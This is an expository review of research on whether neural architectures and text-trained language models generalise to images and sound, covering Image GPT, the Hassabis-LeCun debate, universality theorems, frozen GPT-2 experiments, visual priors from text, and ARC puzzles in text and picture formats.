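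The first writer denied making either claim. Their point was about roadblocks, meaning abilities that existing methods could never acquire through more data and computing alone. People had proposed common sense and reasoning as roadblocks, and one network's success was some evidence of what others of the same design could learn. The critic accepted that this made more sense. The first writer became less confident during the discussion, partly because someone suggested that GPT-3 merely remixed its training text.

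The critic was right about the trained models. Image GPT's vocabulary contains no words, so it cannot process a written question, and GPT-2 cannot process Image GPT's colour numbers. Neither model therefore gained or lost a modality. The evidence about roadblocks still holds, but only for the architecture. A similar limit applies to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3. It cites Image GPT as one example of a simple network that competes with the most complex alternatives once scaled up. Image GPT exceeded that claim on CIFAR-10 but trailed SimCLR by more than four points on ImageNet.

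Another participant pointed out that knowledge is easier to extract from GPT-3 than from Image GPT. A user can get a translation or a summary from GPT-3 by typing a request. Image GPT can complete a picture when given half of it, but it is hard to see how anyone could phrase "which animal is this?" as a picture to be completed. Extracting that knowledge requires attaching a classifier to the right layer. A model may therefore contain knowledge that nobody has yet found a way to extract, so this participant thought the probe results mattered even to people who had expected them.

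By Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test, Image GPT never tries to classify anything, because all its outputs are attempts to predict the next pixel. The probe shows that the network holds information about categories, but only the network and the probe's classifier together can name them.

### Hassabis and LeCun on general intelligence

In December 2025 two prominent researchers took up a broader version of this dispute. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks people only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which people play poorly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough positions in memory.

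Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a system is general if its architecture is, in theory, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described both human brains and AI foundation models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. On chess, he found it more telling that people had invented the game with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

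Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete and argue that it would not matter if they were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. On their account, people overlook the rest because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

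Fortune (2026) reported that in January Hassabis called existing models "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, so he did not mean that they can already do everything. The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, later said that they still could not learn from experience. Both remarks are about trained models, so they are consistent with the architecture being general.

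### What the universality theorems establish

Hassabis's argument draws on a family of mathematical results about what networks can represent. The oldest is the universal approximation theorem, which *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025) summarises. Take any continuous function *f* on a bounded range of inputs, and any tolerance ε, however small. Some network *g* with a single hidden layer, if it is wide enough, satisfies

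|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input x in the range.

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved a comparable result for transformers with positional information. If some continuous function maps photographs to correct descriptions, some transformer can approximate it to any desired accuracy.

The theorem does not establish how large that transformer must be or whether training would find its weights. It also does not distinguish transformers from much simpler designs, because networks with one hidden layer are universal approximators too. If universal approximation were enough for generality, researchers would have had general architectures decades before they had one that could describe a photograph.

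Turing-completeness is a stronger property, since it covers programs that run for any number of steps, but transformers have it only under certain conditions. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers that answer without intermediate notes in TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Transformers that can write unlimited notes can imitate any Turing machine by recording its memory in the notes and carrying out its steps one at a time. Some proofs also assume numbers of unlimited precision. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) quotes this caveat from an influential 2021 proof: "Transformers with fixed precision are not Turing complete."

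Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, add that many earlier proofs construct a different transformer for each maximum input length. They prove that no single transformer of finite precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes intermediate notes. One reason is that its position codes eventually repeat. A transformer with tools and external memory does not have this limit.

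This is only a mild objection to Hassabis, because he wrote about approximate Turing machines. No physical computer has unlimited memory either, and the bicycle photograph is a finite input. The word "learning" in his claim is a bigger problem, because the theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained transformers. The theories were much more reliable when they predicted that a task would be hard than when they predicted that it would be easy. For example, several of them class parity (deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones) as easy, yet small transformers could not learn even their training examples. The paper also found that transformers needed different ways of encoding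 position for different tasks in order to handle longer inputs. Someone has to choose the encoding, so the architecture does not adapt to every problem without engineering, even when all the problems are strings of symbols.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem establishes

LeCun's side relies on a theorem that seems to support the opposite conclusion. It states, roughly, that no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. For example, three black or white pixels can form eight pictures. Suppose someone has labelled each picture "yes" or "no", and a learner has seen six of the labels. The other two labels can take four combinations. If every combination is equally likely, the learner will on average get one of the two right, whatever rule it follows.

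Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a system able to learn anything computable is not feasible. They also argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. In their example, a model that folds both proteins and laundry should do worse at each task than a specialist.

The theorem gives little support to that last step, because it assumes that every possible labelling is equally likely, which is far from true of real problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues from compression that almost all possible data are patternless, since fewer than one in a thousand strings of zeros and ones can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Photographs and sentences, however, are full of patterns. A learner that prefers simple explanations can do well on them, and it does worse only on problems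 that hardly anyone needs to solve. Image GPT is a modest example, since a design that suited the regularities of English also suited those of photographs.

The argument about resources is separate and depends on how much the tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can improve performance on each, while training on conflicting tasks can reduce it. Whether protein and laundry tasks conflict would have to be tested.

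Neither theorem accounts for limited resources, so neither can settle how general a finite system is. Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring systems by how quickly they acquire new skills. By that measure, Image GPT's architecture learned about pictures slowly, with iGPT-L going through 128 million of them, counting repeats, but the trained network then learned quickly. When Chen and colleagues trained a copy from random weights directly on ImageNet's labels, at 48 by 48 pixels, it reached 53.2 per cent accuracy after 18 passes through the data. The pre-trained network matched that in about one pass and finished at 72.6 per cent. This head start came entirely from pictures, because pre-training also began from random weights. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a network first trained on text would have had any head start.

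## Text-trained networks tested on images and sound

Since 2021, several groups have given pictures or sounds to networks trained only on text, to test whether that training helps with other modalities. A good score can have several explanations. The network may recognise what is in the picture, which would be perception. It may have learned from text some general-purpose computation, such as comparing distant items in a sequence, that also works on pixels. Or its weights may be easier to train than random ones.

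### Frozen GPT-2 on pixels and proteins

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, started with the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and about 124 million weights. Each layer has a self-attention part, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feedforward part, which processes each position separately. The researchers froze both parts and trained a new input layer, a new output layer, the vectors that mark each token's position, and the layer norms, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. For CIFAR-10, they trained about 107,000 weights, less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

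The new input and output layers processed each token separately. If recognising a frog required comparing two patches of a picture, the model had to compare them using attention weights that GPT-2 had learned from text.

The seven tasks had little to do with language. In one, the network had to recall a string of bits from a half-masked copy, and in another it had to compare two strings bit by bit. In ListOps, it had to work out the result of nested operations such as "the largest of 4, 3 and the smaller of 2 and 3". The other four tasks were to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), classify CIFAR-10 pictures given as patches, classify the same pictures given as 1,024 separate grey pixels, and assign a protein to one of 1,195 folds.

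| Task | Frozen GPT-2 (%) | Frozen random network (%) | Transformer trained in full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100 | 75.8 | 100 |
| Bit comparison | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ListOps | 38.4 | 34.3 | 38 |
| MNIST | 98.0 | 91.7 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10, patches | 68.2 | 61.7 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-10, single pixels | 38.6 | 36.1 | 42 |
| Protein folds | 12.7 | 9.3 | 9 |

In the paper's main comparison, frozen GPT-2 scored 72.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, but this was a 36-layer version. A frozen random network of the same size scored 65.7 per cent. Most of the fully trained transformers were smaller, with three layers for CIFAR-10, because larger ones were unstable on so little data.

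Lu and colleagues took their results as evidence that GPT-2's layers perform computation "that is agnostic to the modality", but their controls support a narrower claim. On CIFAR-10, the frozen network with random weights scored 61.7 per cent, where guessing would give 10. The architecture and the small trained parts therefore account for most of GPT-2's 68.2 per cent, and training on text added 6.5 points. When the researchers trained only the output layer, GPT-2 scored 25 per cent. A similar classifier attached to Image GPT, a much larger network, had scored 96.3.

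In another control, the researchers copied only the scale of GPT-2's weights, drawing random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as the trained ones. On MNIST this raised the random network's score from 91.7 to 97.2 per cent, close to GPT-2's 98.0, so most of the benefit there came from the scale of the weights. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the random network's score to 56.5 per cent, so GPT-2's advantage there must depend on more specific patterns in its weights.

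A low score in this setup is weak evidence that a network lacks the relevant knowledge. When the researchers froze nearly all the parameters of a transformer already trained on labelled photographs, it reached only 72.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, about four points more than GPT-2. Freezing therefore seems to hide much of what even an image-trained network has learned.

### How the learning rate changed the result

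The more surprising claim was that a frozen text-trained network could match one trained in full. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) traced this to a single setting, the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too high, training overshoots and the network may never settle, especially when all the weights can move. Lu and colleagues had used a rate of 0.001 for every task except proteins. When they trained all 12 layers of GPT-2 on CIFAR-10 at that rate, the network reached 32.9 per cent, less than half the frozen network's score. They had acknowledged that keeping the setting unchanged was not ideal.

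Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They chose the rate that worked best on examples held back from training and averaged three runs. They also repaired the ListOps data. The earlier code had cut sequences of up to 2,000 symbols to 512 and dropped the closing brackets, which made the long problems impossible to solve.

| Network | ListOps (%) | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10, patches (%) | CIFAR-10, single pixels (%) |
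|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-2 weights, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random weights, all trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-2 weights, all trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Training all the weights now beat freezing on every task, by more than ten points on three of them. Pretraining on text still helped, but only on some tasks. When all the weights were trained, starting from GPT-2's weights made no difference on CIFAR-10 images split into patches, but added almost six points when the images were split into single pixels. Rothermel and colleagues left open which features of a task produce this benefit. Perhaps classifying a picture from 1,024 separate pixels requires the network to relate many distant tokens, which GPT-2 had already learned to do with words.

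GPT-2's frozen weights beat frozen random weights on all four tasks, which is good evidence that training on text leaves some structure in the weights that is useful elsewhere. On the image tasks, text training raised accuracy by between half a point and ten points. This is not evidence of perception, because GPT-2 could not process an image until people built an input layer for it, and could not label one until it had been trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples.

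### "Learning to see and hear by reading"

Verma and Pilanci (2025), in *Large Language Models Implicitly Learn to See and Hear Just By Reading*, made a stronger claim with a similar method. They replaced GPT-2's text input with a new layer, trained to convert patches of pictures or short stretches of sound into vectors, and added a small classifier at the output. They kept the position vectors that GPT-2 had learned for text. They adjusted the middle layers with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method, rather than freezing them. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and adds a correction to it, the product of two narrow matrices. With the width of 8 used here, the correction to a 768-by-768 matrix has 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824.

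The test datasets were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories), GTZAN (one-second clips of music in ten genres) and FSD-50K (recordings of everyday sounds).

| Dataset | Smallest GPT-2 with LoRA (%) | Largest GPT-2 tested (%) | Comparison network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 80.1, image transformer trained from scratch |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.6 | 92.4 | 95.5, image transformer trained first on other pictures |
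| GTZAN | 66.7 | 68.9 | 63.1, small transformer trained from scratch |
| FSD-50K | 41.4 | 44.1 | 40.4, small transformer trained from scratch |

On images, the text-trained networks came close to the specialised ones but did not beat them. Verma and Pilanci also report that fine-tuning with LoRA beat a frozen GPT-2 on CIFAR-10, by 76.6 per cent to 72.1. They take the 72.1 figure from Lu and colleagues and list it under the smallest GPT-2, but it belongs to the 36-layer model. The smallest model scored 68.2 when frozen, so LoRA helped more than they say.

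On sound, the text-trained networks performed better, but the comparison is less fair than it looks. Verma and Pilanci matched the number of weights that training could change, at roughly one to two million. The networks trained from scratch had no other weights, whereas GPT-2 also had between 87 million and 1.5 billion that stayed fixed. Some of its advantage may come from size alone, because Lu and colleagues had found that even frozen random networks improved on CIFAR-10 as they grew, from 61.7 to 65.7 per cent. Separating the effect of size from that of training on text would require applying LoRA to a GPT-2 with random weights. Without that control, the experiment shows that text-trained weights are a convenient starting point for a classifier, but it does not justify the title's claim that the network had learned to see and hear before it received any pictures or sounds.

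### Which kinds of text prepare a network for vision

GPT-2 came with fixed training data, so none of these experiments could show what in the text had helped. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Han, Tong and colleagues at Meta and the University of Oxford controlled the training text. They trained more than a hundred language models from scratch, gave each the same visual training and compared the results. The experiments took 500,000 GPU hours.

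After training a language model on text, the researchers connected it to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into vectors. They usually used MetaCLIP, an encoder already trained on captioned pictures. They first froze both networks and trained a small connecting layer on a million captioned pictures, then fine-tuned the model on 3.5 million instructions, about two million of which included pictures. They tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures, in four groups: identifying what a picture contains ("general"), reading text and charts, applying science and mathematics ("knowledge"), and solving counting, depth and spatial puzzles ("vision-centric").

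In one series, the researchers varied only the model's size and the amount of web text it was trained on, from none to 100 billion tokens. The models with no text training provide the control missing from Verma and Pilanci's work. Scores generally rose with both size and text, which shows that training on text first makes later visual training more effective. Performance at reading words and charts in pictures depended far more on the model's size than on the amount of text.

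#### Sixteen sources and many mixtures

In the next series, each model had three billion weights and was trained on 30 billion tokens of text from one of 16 sources, including computer code, mathematics, law, biology, literature, food writing and general web pages. The models that did best on vision-centric questions were trained on code, mathematics or academic writing, or on subjects rich in visual description, such as the arts and food. General web text gave the best results on the general questions and on reading text in pictures.

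To separate the two influences, the researchers used another language model to label passages that involved reasoning in code, mathematics or science, and passages that described how things look. The researchers then trained models on mixtures in which one type made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the text. Visual scores kept rising until reasoning text reached 75 per cent. A little visual description helped a good deal, but more of it added almost nothing. In a finer search, the best blend had about 60 per cent reasoning text and 15 per cent visual description.

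The general trend is better supported than those exact percentages. The 30 blends in the finer search scored between 30.7 and 32.7 per cent on average, and two neighbouring blends came within 0.2 points of the best. The researchers also used the same random seed throughout, so they did not measure how much a score would vary if they trained the same model again.

#### Reasoning and perception

Han and colleagues call what a language model brings to visual training its "visual prior", and argue that it has at least two parts. Across 105 models, those that ranked high on general questions also tended to rank high on reading text and charts, with a correlation of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Knowledge and vision-centric scores had a correlation of 0.33. Scores from different pairs had correlations close to zero or slightly negative. The researchers attribute the first pair mainly to perception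 and the second mainly to reasoning.

These correlations are modest, but two other experiments support the division between reasoning and perception. When the researchers replaced MetaCLIP with either of two other encoders, more reasoning text still improved the reasoning-heavy scores in nearly the same way, while the trends in the perception scores changed with the encoder. In the second experiment, removing perception exercises from the visual instruction data caused the largest drops in the perception scores, while removing reasoning exercises had only a small or modest effect on any group of scores. Reasoning seems to come largely from text, while perception depends more on the encoder and on training with pictures.

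The researchers also asked models to explain their answers, and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code reasoning in the training text rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of explanations judged logically sound rose from 4.5 to 9.5 per cent, and the average explanation became more than six times as long. The increase in sound explanations fits the theory, but nine in ten were still judged unsound. The researchers acknowledge that the added length may partly reflect the style of code.

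A larger test compared two models with seven billion weights, each trained on a trillion tokens. One was trained on a data mixture chosen for language tasks, and the other on a balanced mixture with more code and mathematics and much less literature. The third column below shows the balanced model's results after "blind" tuning, in which it first learned from the visual questions and answers without the pictures, then went through the normal visual training.

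| Questions | Language mixture (%) | Balanced mixture (%) | Balanced, with blind tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.9 | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| Text and charts | 21.5 | 23.6 | 22.6 |
| Knowledge | 28.4 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Vision-centric | 46.3 | 46.6 | 47.3 |
| Overall | 37.3 | 38.6 | 39.6 |

The balanced mixture added more than two points to each of the perception groups and less than one to each of the reasoning groups, which is not the pattern the theory predicts. The mixtures differed in several ways at once, so the result does not refute the smaller experiments, but it makes the explanation less certain.

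Blind tuning also suggests that these scores only partly measure vision. Tuning without pictures raised the knowledge score by more than two points and lowered the score for reading text in pictures. A model can evidently answer some of the questions by guessing what a picture probably contains. The researchers found that commercial systems also guess. When they asked GPT-5 which of four objects was visible in a picture but supplied no picture, it answered "a person's arm". Such an answer fails Harding and Sharadin's test of whether a model is trying to do the task, because it cannot change when the picture does.

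The study is strong evidence that text can provide a good starting point for visual training, and fairly strong evidence that some reasoning learned from text carries over to pictures. However, the model relied throughout on an encoder already trained on pictures to process the images.

#### A similar result for sound

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, found similar results for audio under a stricter condition. They joined each of eight language models to Whisper's audio encoder, froze both, and trained only the connector between them on 877 hours of speech, music and other sounds. The choice of language model alone could change the final score by more than ten percentage points. Models that did well on written questions about sound also tended to do well on recordings.

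Because the language models' weights never changed, the differences between them must have existed before they received any audio. But some of those differences may not concern sound, since a model that is better at answering questions of any kind would probably do better on both tests. Each model also wrote the target answers for its own training from written descriptions of the recordings, so a better model produced better training data. The result shows that a language model can use what it learned from text once an encoder and a connector have converted the audio into a form it can process.

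### Telling a model to see or hear

*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) changed only the prompt, whereas the experiments above all involved training. The researchers gave Qwen3 models trained only on text the caption of a photograph or recording, and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what it described. The model then wrote a 128-token continuation, and the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors over it to see whether these averages resembled the vectors that an image or audio encoder produces from the original photograph or recording.

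The vectors of two networks have different lengths and meanings, so nobody can compare them directly. The researchers compared neighbourhoods instead. For each caption they found the *k* other captions whose vectors were most similar according to the language model. They also found the *k* photographs most similar to the matching photograph according to the encoder. The alignment score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

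Alignment = average over all items of |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

Here N(*i*) is the set of neighbours of item *i* in the language model, and M(*i*) is the corresponding set in the encoder. If three of ten neighbours match, the item scores 0.3.

Asking Qwen3-32B to see raised its alignment with an image encoder and lowered its alignment with an audio encoder. Asking it to hear had the opposite effect. When given a caption about nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice wrapped in an omelette, without either request, the model wrote about the dish's popularity in various countries. The caption's neighbours in the model's representation space included a species of lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to see, the model described rice, egg and toppings, and the neighbours included pancakes with blackberries and spaghetti with pork.

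The effect depended on what the model wrote. The cue did not help when the researchers took the vectors from the caption alone, before the model had continued it. Alignment fell when they rewrote the continuations to remove sensory words. It also fell when they added random visual words to the captions, so the description had to suit the scene. In the cue, "describe" worked better than "imagine". The simplest interpretation is that the cue leads the model to write about how things look, and that such descriptions group dishes together.

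The researchers also tested whether the cue improved answers. A separate vision model captioned a set of pictures, and Qwen3-14B answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions from the captions. Asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy from 64.78 to 67.14 per cent (guessing would give about 50). The cue did not improve its calculation or translation.

By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model already had any ability that a prompt brings out. Wang and colleagues' prompts brought out knowledge of what things look and sound like, organised somewhat as an encoder organises it. They describe the model as acting as if it had perceptual evidence for its input, though it had none. The model sees only the caption, so replacing the photograph with another that fits the same caption would not change its output. The cue can also lead a model to invent things. One continuation of the caption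 for a Martian crater map included an unrelated mention of the children's author Dr. Seuss.

A model's internal vectors can change without changing what the model can do. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) cites an experiment by Lepori and colleagues in which language models received a random walk through a hidden network of states. The models' internal vectors came to reflect the network's layout, but the models largely failed to use this information.

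### Spelling, rhyme and the shape of letters

Text has visible and audible properties, so it can be used to test perception without pictures or recordings. Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, built H-Test, a test of ten such properties. A model receives 50 short phrases labelled A or B and must label new ones correctly without being told the rule. In one task the A phrases contain a capital letter in an odd place. In others they end with a punctuation mark, read the same backwards, repeat a word or consist of words that rhyme. Each task has 200 test phrases, half from each group.

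The people who took the test made no mistakes. Six text-only models from 2023 and earlier averaged between 44.8 and 60.4 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Llama 2 did no better with 70 billion weights than with 13 billion. Giving models more examples made little difference, and asking them to reason step by step usually lowered their scores. Lee and Lim fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples of each task and found no significant improvement. They compare the models to Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who knows every fact about colour but has never left a black-and-white room.

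The comparison suits only some of the tasks. A text file records capital letters, punctuation and repeated words completely, and a few lines of ordinary code could detect them without visual input. Tokenisation accounts for part of the difficulty, because a model has to learn separately which letters each token contains, but it should not prevent a model from noticing a repeated word. The hard part here was probably working out the rule, which Lee and Lim deliberately withheld because a model that knew it could solve many tasks by chaining memorised facts, such as that "elephant" starts with E and that E is a vowel. If finding the rule was the main obstacle, the near-chance scores show that models failed to infer the rules from examples, and a better prompt might have brought out the ability.

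Letter shapes are a better test of sight. In a separate set of questions, Lee and Lim asked models what a letter would look like after someone rotated it, flipped it or added a line. Each question had four options, and most models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

#### What later models changed

By the end of the study, newer models scored well above chance, with GPT-4o averaging 75.0 per cent on H-Test and Claude 3 Opus 76.2. On letter shapes, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 by about 15 points. Both newer models accept pictures, so visual training might explain the gains, but they also differ from their predecessors in many undisclosed ways. Lee and Lim tested this explanation on LLaVA, an open model made by adding vision to a text-only one, and it scored 54.9 per cent. They say they cannot explain the newer models' improvement.

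The results for rhyme make a visual explanation even less likely. Claude 2, a text-only model, scored 77.5 per cent on rhymes, the task most closely tied to sound, which is well above chance. Two later models that accept images did worse. Claude 3 Opus scored 68.5 per cent, and GPT-4o scored only 56 per cent despite scoring 94 per cent on palindromes. Lee and Lim's table for the newer models has its column headings in the wrong order, as a comparison with their main table shows, so the scores given here for those models follow the corrected headings.

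Text teaches models something about sound. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, found that a small text-only Llama model represents how its tokens sound, although it arranges vowels differently from the way the human mouth produces them. Applying such knowledge has proved harder. *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* reports that language models consistently struggled with questions about the sounds of words. *Phun-Bench* (2026), a Chinese-language test, found that a model may recall pronunciations accurately and still struggle to judge whether two words sound alike. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) tested how well three language models could mark rhymes in poems in seven languages. Claude did best in four languages, but none of the models matched a specialised rhyme-finding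 program in any language. The models sometimes marked non-rhyming words as rhymes because a more common rhyme scheme would have paired them.

H-Test's near-chance scores therefore describe the models of 2023 better than their successors. The later difficulties with rhyme suggest that models know many pronunciations as separate facts but often make mistakes when comparing two of them, a further step that a person who hears the words can skip.

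## ARC puzzles given as text and as pictures

Lee and Lim's results left open whether models had failed to perceive letters or failed to work out a hidden rule. Puzzles that exist both as text and as pictures can help separate these failures, because researchers can change the format and keep the rule. The best known come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects hold together and that one thing can be inside another.

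### One puzzle in two formats

Suppose a puzzle in the style of ARC includes this pair of grids.

Input:

```
🟥🟥🟥⬛🟥⬛🟥
🟥⬛🟥⬛🟥⬛🟥
🟥🟥🟥⬛🟥🟥🟥
```

Output:

```
🟥🟥🟥⬛🟥⬛🟥
🟥🟨🟥⬛🟥⬛🟥
🟥🟥🟥⬛🟥🟥🟥
```

Most people will see a closed box and an open cup, and notice that the inside of the box has turned yellow. A language model usually receives the same pair as rows of numbers, in which 0 stands for black, 2 for red and 4 for yellow:

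```
Input:  [[2,2,2,0,2,0,2],[2,0,2,0,2,0,2],[2,2,2,0,2,2,2]]
Output: [[2,2,2,0,2,0,2],[2,4,2,0,2,0,2],[2,2,2,0,2,2,2]]
```

The middle row of the input alternates between 2 and 0, and nothing within that row distinguishes the zero that changes from the two zeros that don't. The model has to compare each zero with the numbers above and below it, which are a whole row away in the sequence, as in Image GPT's unrolled pictures. Checking whether a large, irregular shape is closed means following its wall across many rows.

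Numbers make other relations easier to detect. Two cells with the same number certainly have the same colour, and a model can count seven entries in a row without judging the width of a red block. But numbers also create relations that the picture lacks. Since 2 + 2 = 4, a model might conclude that an enclosed cell takes the sum of the numbers on either side of it. That rule fits the example, but in a new grid with green walls (3) it would give magenta (6), when the intended answer is still yellow (4).

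### Chollet's definition and the critic's argument

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Someone who plays chess well after ten games has shown more of it than someone who needed ten thousand, even if they now play equally well. Without its weightings, his measure averages the following quantity over a range of tasks that the system learns to do:

efficiency = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

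Generalization difficulty is how far the solution goes beyond what the practice material shows. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is what it received while learning. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 paper written as a dialogue, questions whether the intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one way intelligence shows itself.

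The definition gives the critic a stronger argument than the complaint about reformatting alone. If a model fails on the picture of the box and the cup but succeeds on the numbers, it has had help from whoever wrote out the numbers. That person had already decided that the picture consists of 21 equal cells, that each cell has one colour, and that nothing else matters. A solver new to such pictures would have to work this out. In Chollet's fraction, the help counts among the priors, so it increases the denominator and lowers the model's efficiency even if the answer is correct. It also conflicts with his requirement for developer-aware generalization, because a person saw the puzzle first and prepared the model for it. The person therefore did part of the solving, and a model that always needs such help is not general by itself.

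How large a part the person plays depends on whether they tailored the format to the puzzle. A script of about a dozen lines can convert every ARC puzzle to text, including ones not yet written, and it contains nothing about boxes or cups. If the script also marked every enclosed cell with a special symbol, it would give away most of the answer. A useful check is whether someone who had not seen the puzzle would have chosen the same format.

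The defender can reply that people also receive the puzzle in a prepared format. Before a person starts thinking about the puzzle, the visual system has grouped neighbouring red cells into shapes and separated them from the background. This ability comes from evolution and early childhood, and nobody lowers a person's score because of it. Chollet chose core knowledge as the basis for ARC so that people and machines could start from similar priors. The organisers of ARC tests also prepare the format for people, since ARC's files store the grids as numbers and software has to turn them into the coloured pictures that people see.

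This reply works well against the claim that the model contributed little, since the script cannot solve any puzzles, but less well against the claim that the model depends on people. A person can use the same eyes for every new kind of problem, whereas the ARC script would not work on a maze photographed at an angle, and someone would have to write a new one.

### The same puzzles in both formats

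Early language models received ARC puzzles as text, while people saw them as pictures, and some researchers argued that only a model that accepts pictures could be compared fairly with people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) tested both formats using ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles that each focus on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". GPT-4 received the puzzles as text, with a detailed prompt that included a worked example, while its multimodal version, GPT-4V, received pictures of the simplest ones. GPT-4V did worse with pictures than GPT-4 did with text, and both did far worse than people.

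Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. They gave three models the same 480 ConceptARC tasks in each format, with one attempt per task. In some runs the models could also write and run Python programs. The table gives the results at medium reasoning effort.

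| Solver | Text (%) | Text, with Python (%) | Pictures (%) | Pictures, with Python (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

o3 did slightly better than people when the tasks were given as text. When they were given as pictures, every model failed at least 94 per cent of them unless it could use Python. These models had all been trained on images, so a missing input layer does not explain the gap. Part of it may come from the answer format. The models had to write the output grid as numbers in both conditions, so with a picture they had to read the cells, find the rule and translate the result into digits. They often got the size of the grid wrong, which makes an answer wrong even when the reasoning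 is sound.

Python raised o3's score on pictures by more than 23 percentage points but did not improve its score on text. The model used the extra programs largely to analyse the image with computer-vision libraries. In effect, it built its own converter, which weakens the objection that a person had to reformat the puzzle. However, people had written the libraries, and the model still failed seven out of ten tasks.

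#### Whether the models found the intended rule

Beger and colleagues also asked each model to state its rule. They sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the puzzle designer's intention, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit at all. In over 90 per cent of the cases they checked, the model's grid followed from its stated rule, so the rules are a reasonable guide to how the models reached their answers.

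In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects from a stack. Gemini, given the puzzle as text, proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by "their color value", and removing the first two. The rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong answer for the test grid. Colours have no numerical order in a picture, so only the text format made this mistake possible. About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers on text came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify another 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended, people would be roughly level with o3. That is unlikely, because people also mentioned objects and shapes in their rules far more often than the models did, while the models wrote more about cells,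 rows and values. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they had only the numbers.

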